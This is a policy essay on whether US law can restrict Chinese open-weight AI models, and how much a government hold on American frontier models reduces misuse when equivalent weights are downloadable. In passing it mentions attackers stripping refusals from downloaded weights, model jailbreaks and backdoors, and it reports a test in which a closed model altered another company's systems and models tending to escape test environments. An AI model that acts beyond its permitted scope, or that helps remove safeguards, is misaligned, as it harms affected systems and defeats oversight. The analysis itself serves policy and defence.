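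GLM-5.3 is more informative, because it came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits and Chinese officials still let Zhipu publish the weights. If Beijing has a danger threshold for intervening, it is apparently higher than the one at which Anthropic restricted its own model. If someone used a Chinese open-weight model to attack a Chinese bank or power company, that might still change officials' minds faster than any test score would.

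Beijing might also stop developers from publishing their best models because Chinese AI is doing well. The commerce ministry plans to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, which suggests that the catalogue is meant to protect China's lead in some fields as well as to prevent harm. Publishing Chinese models gives little away to the United States while they trail American ones, but if they moved ahead, releasing them would give American companies better models than their own.

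Premise 2 is therefore fairly safe for the next few releases but much less safe over several years. Zhipu's delayed GLM-5.5 should be an early test. It would have about 3 trillion weights, roughly four times as many as the company's current models and well above the threshold in the draft. If Zhipu publishes the weights soon after launch, the licence will probably have been as automatic as the ministry promised. If Zhipu withholds them, either the government or the company's shareholders could be the cause. The government would be a more likely cause if Moonshot and DeepSeek stopped publishing at the same time.

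## What US law can do about weights published abroad

US law can reach most of the American companies that store, run or use a Chinese model, but it can do little about a criminal or a foreign government with a private copy. So the third premise of the bypass argument, that US law cannot keep the weights from the people who would misuse them, is largely right. By December 2026 the administration had banned DeepSeek in federal agencies, tightened restrictions on Chinese companies' access to American chips abroad, and discussed several other measures. Most of these measures would affect which models American businesses choose, but few would make a cyberattack harder to carry out.

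### From the download site to the private copy

Chinese developers usually post their weights on Hugging Face, an American company, and the US government could try to force it to remove them. An order would have to come quickly, because anyone who has the files can post them elsewhere, and GLM-5.2's 1.51 terabytes take less than three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second. Alibaba runs a similar site in China, ModelScope, where an American order has no force. Removal from Hugging Face would hardly delay someone looking for a particular model, though it would put off people who were only curious.

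Many people who use models this large never download the weights. They pay a cloud company to run the model and send it requests over the internet. The US government could require American cloud companies to stop offering a model, check who their customers are, or filter and log requests. A ban is harder to enforce when a customer rents servers and loads the weights itself, because the cloud company may not know what is running on them. To find out, it would have to inspect its customers' work, which many businesses would object to.

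A company that builds a Chinese model into its own product is easier to find. Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Reuters report *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb has lawyers, auditors and assets in the United States, and would probably obey a rule against using Qwen. But the rule would have to define "Chinese model", and a business may be using one of Qwen's many derivatives under another name. Covering every derivative would require companies to trace the origins of the models they use. If the rule covered only the original models, companies could avoid it with a little further training.

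Someone who runs a private copy of the weights doesn't rely on a hosting company that could refuse them service. Congress could make it a crime to possess certain weights, but investigators would seldom discover possession unless the owner also did something else, such as breaking into a network, which is already a crime. If the owner is abroad, American prosecutors need another government to make the arrest.

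### Keeping a product out and keeping a capability away

Governments restrict foreign models to keep Chinese products out of American businesses (market exclusion) and to keep dangerous capabilities from criminals or hostile states, whichever model provides them (capability denial). These two goals need different tools.

The two aims also need different measures of success. If a ban leads 95 of every 100 American companies to drop Chinese models, it has mostly achieved exclusion. But if it keeps a dangerous model from 95 of every 100 hacking groups, the other five can still attack with it, and they are likely to be the most skilled.

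Exclusion can be worthwhile even if it does not hinder attackers. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* warns that an open model may contain a backdoor, a hidden flaw that lets an outsider in. It cites reports that 10 per cent of US businesses using open-source AI tools had found malicious code in their systems. That figure covers open-source tools in general, so it does not show that Chinese models are worse than others. A government might also want to keep American companies from depending on suppliers that Beijing can influence.

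The two aims are easy to confuse because "cybersecurity" can refer to either. After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, the administration reportedly revived a push to ban Chinese models on cybersecurity grounds (Uko, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*). An American company might suffer a breach because the Chinese model it uses has a backdoor, or because hackers used a Chinese model to attack it. A ban on business use would help with backdoors but wouldn't stop hackers from using the models. Uko adds that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce.

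### Measures aimed at American users and hosts

In July the administration was considering ways to discourage Chinese models without banning them outright. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises an Axios report, lists regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings as options.

In October, the Trump administration ordered a ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies (Farrell (2026), in *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies*). A government needs little authority to decide what software its own employees use. The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) predicts that the order will also influence software firms and cloud providers. A supplier that sells to both agencies and private customers may find it simpler to remove DeepSeek everywhere than to maintain two versions.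 But the order does not by itself cover Zhipu or Moonshot, whose models have done better in hacking tests.

Security advisories are not binding, so the government can issue them without new powers. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber director's office have considered one that would discourage the use of Chinese models. Insurers and auditors might give it some force by asking clients who ignored it to explain why. The September advisory on distillation addressed how Chinese companies train their models, not whether Americans should use them.

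In November Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters called this a "name and shame" approach, which would avoid new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule. Disclosure would put the most pressure on well-known consumer brands, less on businesses that customers never see, and none on criminals, who would not comply.

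The administration considered a tougher measure in 2025. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that a possible executive order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breaches. Nobody can currently prove that a large model has no hidden flaws, so a cautious host would probably have dropped Chinese models altogether. An executive order can't by itself give victims a new right to sue, so the liability condition would have needed support from an existing statute. It also wouldn't have covered attacks by people running their own copies.

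A 2019 executive order on technology supply chains lets the Commerce Department ban transactions involving information technology from companies under a foreign adversary's control. In 2024, Commerce used this power to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to American customers. A similar order against a Chinese developer could bar American companies from hosting its models or building them into products. Axios reported that Commerce had considered supply-chain restrictions on Chinese AI, but the department had not announced any against the leading open-weight developers by December 2026.

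### Measures aimed at the Chinese developer

Commerce also considered using the Entity List against several Chinese AI laboratories. The list restricts what listed companies may receive from the United States, as the research company Kharon explains. An American who downloads a Chinese model is receiving technology, and normally sends the developer nothing that would need a licence. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* reverses this when it describes a listing as effectively blocking American access to a laboratory's technology without a licence.

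Putting a developer on the Entity List does little to stop Americans from downloading its models. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025, and when Zhipu published GLM-5.2 seventeen months later, Americans could download it like anyone else. A listing can still hurt a developer by cutting off chips and software. It may also deter American companies from using the developer's models if they misread the listing or expect harsher measures to follow.

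Sanctions would go further, because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the Treasury freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans from dealing with it. The effect on open weights would depend partly on the licence. Large companies that sell hosted access to Kimi K3 need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and sanctions on Moonshot would make that agreement illegal for an American host. GLM-5.2's MIT licence requires no agreement with Zhipu, so a host could argue that it was not dealing with Zhipu.

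The emergency-powers act also does not let the president regulate imports of "information or informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. No court has decided whether the exemption covers model weights, but a developer's lawyers would argue that it does. Supply-chain orders depend on the same act, so they have the same limit.

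Congress could pass a law giving the government clear authority over American hosts and businesses. Just Security describes a 2025 bill by Senator Josh Hawley that would have banned imports of all AI models from China, including open ones, along with exports to China. Such a law would still have no effect on downloads in other countries.

| Tool | Legal basis | Who must comply | Main gap | Position in December 2026 |
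|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in federal agencies | Government control of its own systems | Agencies | Private users | Ordered for DeepSeek in October |
| Security advisory | No new power needed | Nobody | Anyone who ignores it | Considered |
| Disclosure of Chinese models | Undecided | US businesses | Private copies, users abroad | Under discussion in November |
| Liability for hosts | Would need an existing statute | US hosts | Hosts abroad, private copies | Considered in 2025, not adopted |
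| Supply-chain order | Emergency-powers act and 2019 order | US hosts and businesses | Hosts abroad, private copies | Considered |
| Entity List | Export Control Reform Act | Anyone sending US items to a listed firm | Downloads from that firm | Zhipu on it since 2025; wider use considered |
| Sanctions | Emergency-powers act | Americans dealing with the developer | Free downloads, users abroad | Not among the options Axios reported |
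| Controls on exporting weights | Export Control Reform Act | Exporters of closed weights | Published weights | Issued in January 2025, not enforced |
| Controls on chips and remote computing | Export Control Reform Act | Chip sellers, data centres abroad | People running existing models | Tightened in November |

### Where export controls can still work

Khawam argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work afterwards, though "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a place where a few companies within the government's reach control something that others need and cannot easily copy. Published weights are a poor chokepoint because anyone who downloads them can supply them to others.

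The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires Commerce, when it controls an emerging technology, to consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how the control would affect American developers, and how well it would limit the technology's spread. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) applies these criteria and concludes that many controls on AI software would be ineffective. The main US attempt to control weights, a Biden administration rule of January 2025, did not cover published weights. It required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. The rule also applied to closed weights that foreign companies had made with American chips.

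Because of this exclusion, a Chinese company with a large closed model could escape the control by publishing the weights, which is what the control's designers would least want it to do with a dangerous model. The title of *The Open-Weight Paradox* refers to this gap between strict export controls and a broad exemption for published models. The problem is now mostly theoretical, because Commerce does not enforce the rule (Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*).

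The Commerce Department could stop an American developer from publishing a model's weights before anyone else has a copy, but the administration has shown little interest in doing so. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested that the administration opposed export controls on open-weight models (Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025)), and a year later the White House left open models out of its review framework. Commerce could not block the release of a Chinese model this way, because that decision belongs to the Chinese government.

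Chips are a better target for US controls than published weights, because only a few companies make the most powerful chips and they can't be downloaded. Commerce's November rule extended the chip controls to computing that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes this as aligning the treatment of remote access with existing controls on shipments. The bureau issued the rule under the 2018 act without first asking for public comment.

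The rule puts much of the compliance work on suppliers. Chip exporters and data centres must find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers, and sellers need new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Overseas data centres that serve companies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran must identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Representative Michael Lawler's remote-access bill, which the House passed in January, would write such controls into law.

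These measures are much better at denying future capabilities than existing ones, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for months, while running one takes far fewer. The November rule may delay the next Chinese model, but it does little about those already online. Compressed to four bits each, GLM-5.2's 753 billion weights occupy about 377 gigabytes, though the model loses some quality. That fits on one server with eight data-centre chips of the kind Nvidia was selling in 2023. No plausible chip control would keep that much computing power from a determined criminal group.

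### A hospital, a cloud company and a criminal group

Suppose a hospital in Ohio wants to summarise patients' records with a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers. Patient data would stay in the building, but the hospital might worry about hidden flaws in the model. Nearly every measure in the table that applies to businesses would influence the hospital. It would probably obey a supply-chain order and take an advisory seriously, and it might abandon the project just to avoid a disclosure on its website. Market exclusion would succeed here, but the hospital would lose a cheap and private tool. Exclusion would not prevent any attacks, because the hospital would not have used the model for one. It could even hamper the hospital's defence if its security staff needed a model that would analyse malicious code without refusing, as Hugging Face did in the summer.

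An American cloud company that sells access to the same model is a more useful target. It can see its customers' accounts and, if its contracts allow, their requests. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on AI, argues that the firms that provide access to models are often in the best position to act. The government could require hosts to verify customers, look for signs of attacks and close abusive accounts, wherever the model came from. This would restore some of the protections that closed models have. Hosts may also have duties under existing export law. A Just Security essay on model outputs explains that this law covers controlled technical information even when an AI system wrote it. An American host that sent such information to a foreign customer might therefore be exporting it, even if the model was Chinese.

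Rules for hosts would stop some attackers, mainly those without the skill or money to run a large model themselves. But hosts in other countries offer the same models, and customers can switch to them within minutes. If American hosts dropped the models, the US government would also lose its ability to track the customers who left. Requiring hosts to monitor for misuse would therefore probably prevent more of it than banning them from hosting the models, although a ban would do more to keep the models out of the US market.

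Premise 3 holds almost without qualification for criminal groups abroad and hostile states. Suppose a foreign criminal group wants the model for extortion. It downloads the weights from a Chinese site, trains away the refusals and runs the model on a server rented under a false name. The procurement ban, the disclosure rule and liability for American hosts do not affect the group. Sanctions might make payments harder, but extortion gangs already know how to move money secretly. American officials may be able to seize a server, or persuade another government to do so, after they have identified the group. A hostile state is even harder to stop because it has its own data centres and police.

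### Whether open models should face the same duties

MacCarthy thinks the government should require developers to reduce a model's risks to an acceptable level whether or not they publish the weights. He points to Meta, which plans to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 after the closed version 1.1 altered another company's systems during a test. He argues that it would make no sense to excuse the new version from testing because people can download it. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), he argues that safety testing should be mandatory for Chinese models, as for all others.

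One objection to testing an open model's safeguards is that users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove a closed model's safety features through fine-tuning, and that this is no reason to leave them out. His answer is convincing for accidents, because a business that deploys an open model normally doesn't want to remove its safeguards, and benefits if the developer has checked whether the model tends to escape its test environment. His answer is less convincing for misuse, because a closed model's developer controls the fine-tuning and can close the account of anyone who misuses it.

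Another objection is that duties on American publishers don't apply to foreign ones. If Meta has to test a model for months and Zhipu doesn't, users who want open weights may choose Zhipu's. An essay in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow Chinese progress, and would steer the world towards Chinese models. That is a serious objection to a ban on American open weights, but a testing requirement need not end their development. The current exemption may also favour Chinese companies, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House AI adviser, told Axios that it could give the open-source ones a "boost".

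MacCarthy would deal with the imbalance by requiring every model to comply before it could enter the American market. Washington could enforce this through hosts and businesses, without needing power over the developer. Evaluators might not need a Chinese company's cooperation either, because they can download the weights and test them. American cloud companies could then offer only models that had passed. This would exclude models based on their safety rather than their nationality, and it would give Chinese developers a commercial reason to submit models before release.

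Such a system also needs a way to ban models that fail. MacCarthy compares the difficulty of enforcing a ban with that of gun control and laws against child pornography, which governments enforce even though some offenders evade them. The child pornography comparison is closer because both bans cover files. A ban on a file can greatly reduce casual use, and respectable companies will refuse to store it. But people who badly want the file can still find it, and the bypass argument is about those people. Equal duties would be most useful for ordinary deployments and for American weights that no foreign developer has yet matched.

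### The First Amendment

Requiring a licence to publish weights might also be unconstitutional. The First Amendment protects speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission to speak. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

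The closest precedents concern encryption software, which the government treated as a controlled export in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program called Snuffle. As an essay in Lawfare recounts, a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that the code was expressive enough for First Amendment protection, even though it also performed a function. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled first. The opinion therefore has no legal force, but other courts have often cited it. In 2000 another appeals court, in Junger v. Daley, also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

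Source code communicates ideas between people as well as instructing a machine, because programmers write it and other programmers read it. But nobody writes a model's weights one by one, and nobody can learn much by reading them. A court could reasonably conclude that weights are closer to a machine part than to an essay. Developers could reply that large language models are closely tied to speech because, as a different Lawfare essay explains, they are by definition trained on a body of speech. Developers can also argue that they choose what a model learns and how it answers, much as an editor chooses what to print.

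Vagle's advice is prudent because the government would not have to win this argument first. In Freedman v. Maryland, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a permission system for speech to have a short, fixed time for the decision, quick review by a court, and a censor who carries the burden of proof. A 30-day limit with a published standard and a prompt appeal would come fairly close to meeting these requirements. Commerce's June letter to Anthropic, which was confidential and took effect at once, would be a poor model for a rule on publishing weights.

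Unlike an American publisher, a Chinese company acting abroad has no First Amendment rights, but Americans have some right to receive information from other countries, and American hosts have rights of their own. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that stopped American app stores and hosts from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court relied on the danger that China would collect Americans' personal data. That reason would not apply easily to open weights, because a company can run the model on its own servers without sending any data to China. To defend a ban on hosting such a model, the government would have to show some other danger, such as a backdoor or a serious risk of misuse. If the reason were misuse, a court might well ask how much the ban would reduce it while the same weights remained available abroad.

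## What approval prevents once a comparable model can be downloaded

The fourth premise of the bypass argument is that restricting an American model prevents little harm once people can download an equivalent one. This is mostly right for deliberate misuse, but only from the day the equivalent weights are released. Until then, approval can keep a dangerous capability from some attackers, and defenders can use the time to prepare. In 2026 some large software makers used that time well, but the volunteers who maintain open-source software could not keep up. The premise does not apply to damage that an American model does by itself.

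### Foreign availability

American export law has a term for the idea behind this premise. Foreign availability exists when buyers can get a comparable item from outside the United States so easily that controlling the American one achieves nothing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, still in the federal code in June 2026, sets four tests:

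1. The item is available in fact, because the country in question makes it or can get it from a third country.
2. The source is outside the United States.
3. There is enough of the item to make the American control ineffective.
4. Its quality is comparable to that of the American item.

If an item passes all four tests, the Commerce Secretary must lift the national security control or grant the licence, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse. The president can override this, but must then negotiate with the supplying countries' governments to end the foreign supply.

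Congress gives foreign availability less weight in export controls than it once did. Under a 1988 amendment, the government could keep unilateral national security controls only on items with no foreign availability, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). The 2018 law that now governs most export controls is less strict. The US Code's *Statement of policy* (2019) states that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad "generally are less effective" and directs the government to limit them to protecting specific American interests.

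The four tests in these rules are a useful way to compare Zhipu's GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, though the rules do not govern the release of AI models. GLM-5.3 clearly passes the first two tests. It also passes the third because anyone can copy a file, though not everyone has the hardware to run it. The fourth, comparable quality, is in dispute because GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits but there is less evidence about long attacks. The bureau's definition of comparable quality includes any attribute relevant to the purpose of the control. If the purpose is to stop hackers, weak safeguards make GLM-5.3 a better substitute and could make up for some lack of ability.

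### The encryption precedent

The best-known dispute over foreign availability concerned encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption partly so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign communications. Under a 1992 deal, companies could get quick approval to export products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could crack such a key in about a month, according to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005). In a well-designed system, each extra bit doubles the work of trying every possible key, so a 56-bit key, the American standard, was about 65,000 (2¹⁶) times harder to crack.

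Foreign customers could get encryption stronger than 40 bits from suppliers outside the United States. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey partly funded by an industry group, found 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit standard, and foreign products were on average as good as American ones. One German company, Brokat, had taken half of the European market for internet banking software by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers.

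In 1996 President Clinton determined that encryption exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and he stopped applying the foreign availability rules to encryption. Those rules still exclude it. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, also in 1996, found that American software still dominated world markets.

The controls also had a purpose that foreign products did not entirely defeat. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. Encryption marks a message as interesting when few messages are encrypted, but once most are, even weakly, the equipment can no longer sort them. The controls could therefore be useful as long as most people did not encrypt, even though a spy could buy a strong product in Germany. They also affected Americans, because software companies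 that made more than half their sales abroad and disliked maintaining two versions of a product often sold the exportable version at home too.

The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the US government retreated from its limits on encryption exports. In late 1996 it allowed exports of products with 56-bit encryption if the maker promised to add, within two years, a way for the authorities to recover keys. It dropped that condition in 1998. From January 2000, companies could export encryption of any strength to most non-government customers after a technical review.

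Foreign competition was only one reason for the change. Online commerce needed strong encryption, some courts were treating source code as protected speech, and free software was hard to control. Slashdot's *Open Source's Role in Lowering Export Restrictions* quotes a later article in which Diffie and Landau call open-source software "a serious threat" to the effectiveness of the controls. The government never formally conceded the argument about foreign availability, and in the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* it still judged the remaining controls effective.

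After the retreat, the rules still required a technical review. A company could ship its product to non-government customers 30 days after submitting it. This is close to the voluntary framework of June 2026, which allows up to 30 days for review. The industry could accept a review of that length, and most American companies supported the new rules.

Encryption is a poor guide to AI on cost and on the number of foreign suppliers. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer new to cryptography, wrote an email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed, but no single programmer could afford to train a frontier model. The 1999 survey found 512 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products, while the supply of near-frontier open weights depends mainly on three Chinese developers. A president trying to end foreign supply through negotiation would therefore have to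 deal mainly with one government over AI, rather than the dozens involved in encryption.

The second difference from encryption is that new AI models soon surpass old ones. Strong encryption stays strong enough for years, so a good foreign product was a lasting substitute. A Chinese model that matches an American one from April doesn't replace a much better one from November. A finding of foreign availability for AI would therefore apply to a particular level of capability, not to frontier models in general. Even if approval stopped restricting access to each capability a few months after it first appeared, it could still restrict access to newer ones.

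### What a delay changes

Approval affects guarded and unguarded access differently. Guarded access means using a closed model through its developer's service, with filters and account checks. Unguarded access means using a private copy, from which the user can remove the safeguards. Suppose an American company finishes a model on day zero, the government holds it for D months, and Chinese weights of equal capability normally appear L months after day zero.

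If the Chinese developer does not depend on American models, unguarded access begins after L months whatever the government does, and approval changes only when guarded access begins. If the developer has to learn from the American model, the hold also delays unguarded access, to month D + L. The table shows the results for lags of four and seven months, the ends of the range that UK AISI found for hacking.

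| Hold | Lag | Guarded access begins | Unguarded access, independent developer | Unguarded access, dependent developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | Month 0 | Month 4 | Month 4 |
| 30 days | 4 months | Month 1 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
| Refusal | 4 months | Never | Month 4 | Once the developer can manage without the model |
| None | 7 months | Month 0 | Month 7 | Month 7 |
| 30 days | 7 months | Month 1 | Month 7 | Month 8 |
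| Refusal | 7 months | Never | Month 7 | Once the developer can manage without the model |

The table assumes that the Chinese model fully matches the American one, that the Chinese developer publishes the weights immediately, and that no other American company offers the same capability. The lag in the table starts on the day the American model is ready. UK AISI's figures start at public release, so the true lags are probably longer than those figures.

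To see how much harm a hold prevents, suppose unguarded access to a dangerous model causes one unit of harm a month, and guarded access causes a tenth of that because safeguards stop most attacks. Suppose also that the guarded model adds no harm once attackers have an unguarded one. With a four-month lag and no hold, the first year has four months of guarded access and eight of unguarded access, which together cause 0.4 + 8 = 8.4 units of harm.

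| First-year harm | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| No hold | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| 30-day hold, independent developer | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| Refusal, independent developer | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 30-day hold, dependent developer | 7.4 | 4.7 |

Against an independent developer, even a permanent refusal prevents only about 5 per cent of the year's harm with the shorter lag and 12 per cent with the longer one. Against a dependent developer, a one-month hold prevents more than that, because it removes a month of unguarded access. Chinese developers probably fall between the two.

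The result also depends heavily on the quality of the safeguards. If they fail completely, guarded access is as harmful as unguarded access, and refusing approval prevents a third of the year's harm with a four-month lag and over half with a seven-month lag. Approval is therefore most useful against misuse when a capable model has poor safeguards, and a government deciding whether to hold a model should test its safeguards as well as its abilities. Anthropic and the administration were arguing about safeguards in June, specifically about how serious the jailbreak of Fable 5 was.

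Once equivalent weights are public, refusing to approve an American model prevents almost no additional misuse, but it still keeps the model from legitimate users. An approval law could address this by copying the export rule that lets a company request a new decision when a foreign equivalent appears. The Commerce Secretary has four months to answer, which may be too slow for AI, since the next Chinese model could be out by then.

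### The defence window

The calculation above treats the harm from an unguarded model as fixed, but defenders can reduce it. If they get a dangerous model early, they can use it to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers have anything similar. For this reason, UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. The defence window runs from the day defenders get access to the day anyone can download an equivalent model.

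If the Chinese developer is independent, a government hold does not lengthen this window and can shorten it. Under the June order, the government can have a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. If the partners wait the full 30 days, they have three months left of a four-month lag, or six of a seven-month one. Giving them the model on the first day would avoid this loss, but more people could then leak or misuse it.

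Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the main test of the idea so far. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, but did not release it to the public. Within a month or so, those organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times the usual number of fixes into its latest release.

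Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and reported flaws to the maintainers. Openwall (2026) preserves Anthropic's figures for 22 May, and Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) gives those for 2 November.

| Open-source flaws found with Claude models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
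| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

GLM-5.3's weights were public by 22 October, at most six and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By then, maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. If GLM-5.3 is a close enough substitute for Mythos Preview, anyone could download a comparable model while most of those flaws were still unfixed.

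In May, Anthropic said few flaws had been fixed partly because it normally allows 90 days before publishing a flaw, and most of that time had not yet passed. By November, it had. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, fewer than 40 per cent of those flaws would have been fixed. The real position may be somewhat better, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) acknowledges that many reported findings were duplicates, so some of the 1,596 may not have needed their own fix.

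Critics think the project achieved even less. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier disputes that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding details. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers, but it leaves outsiders dependent on Anthropic's numbers. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 findings marked as fixed. It also noted that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

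Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's figures and found that some of it depends on an interpretation the figures don't support. The article also points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source work. When partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly fix flaws in their own products, those fixes don't appear in the public count, so the most favourable evidence for Glasswing is the hardest to check.

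It is also unclear how many attacks the fixes prevented. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. The fixes may have come in time, or most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers.

### Why repairs take so long

Checking and reporting flaws now takes longer than finding them. By November, Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of the reviewed findings had reached maintainers. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 without independent review, which saved time but left them to identify the false alarms. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

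More time helps less if too few people are available to fix the flaws. Between May and November, maintainers patched about 100 of the reported flaws a month, while the number reported grew by about 650 a month. At that rate, a hold that delayed Chinese weights by 30 days would have allowed about 100 more fixes. Paying more people to check and repair open-source software might do as much without keeping a model from anyone. Business customers, whose own staff repair their code, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model less capable than Mythos Preview.

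Users remain at risk after maintainers release a fix until they install it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, so the time between disclosure and attack is shrinking. The published fix can be such a clue, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. Early access therefore protects most where software updates itself quickly, and least in places such as hospitals and factories, where an update may have to wait until a machine can be switched off.

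Some defences help against flaws that haven't been fixed, or even found. Anthropic recommends requiring more than a password to log in, keeping detailed logs, and setting up networks more securely from the start. The Atlantic Council observed in June that open-source projects were already moving effort from finding more flaws to hardening their software.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner gives a more general account of the defence window, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". She argues against proposals to keep dangerous models from malicious people indefinitely. Her argument centres on the difference between policies aimed at the frontier and policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. A government can track how fast AI is advancing by watching the few largest training projects, but to stop novices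 from hacking a power grid, it has to control every model above a certain level of capability. The cost of building such a model falls steeply after the first one is built.

Toner compares this with a world in which making a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium. Inspectors could track the material at first, but eventually they would need to watch anyone with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that real nuclear controls were enormously costly and were enforceable only because weapons need enriched uranium. Published weights have no comparable physical ingredient for inspectors to track.

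Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why frontier developers can still stay ahead. Cheaper and more efficient computing lets more developers afford to reach a given capability (the access effect), but it also lets those with the most computing power build more capable models than before (the performance effect). These leading developers will therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, which gives society some warning before those capabilities spread.

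Defenders may also have a better model than attackers, if someone gives them access. Toner thinks giving them access can work in some cases but should be only one part of the effort. A better model can help a hospital's software supplier find flaws, but the hospital still has to install the fixes. For biological threats, her examples of preparation include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines that work against many viruses, and stockpiling protective equipment. Most of these take years, so a lag of four to seven months would cover only a small part of the work.

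There are two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay the spread of a capability for a limited time, which Toner supports and which is the most approval can do. The other is to forecast what the next models will be able to do, so that defenders can start preparing earlier. If testers could foresee a capability six months before any model had it, a four-month lag would become a ten-month buffer, even if every Chinese developer were independent. So against independent developers, the testing done during a government review could help defenders more than the delay, provided the government tells them what it has found.

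Toner worries that the buffer she proposes may be too short or the repairs too difficult, and that a new technique may suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. Zhipu has since done something like this with GLM-5.3, getting its gains in building exploits from a base model whose weights had been public since June.

### Harms that a foreign substitute does not cancel

An open-weight equivalent removes most of the benefit of approval against misuse, but not necessarily all of it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that serving and adapting the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers. An amateur who could have persuaded an American chatbot to help may not manage to run Kimi K3, but could still rent a hosted copy from a company abroad. The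 remaining protection is therefore small, and it will shrink as smaller models improve.

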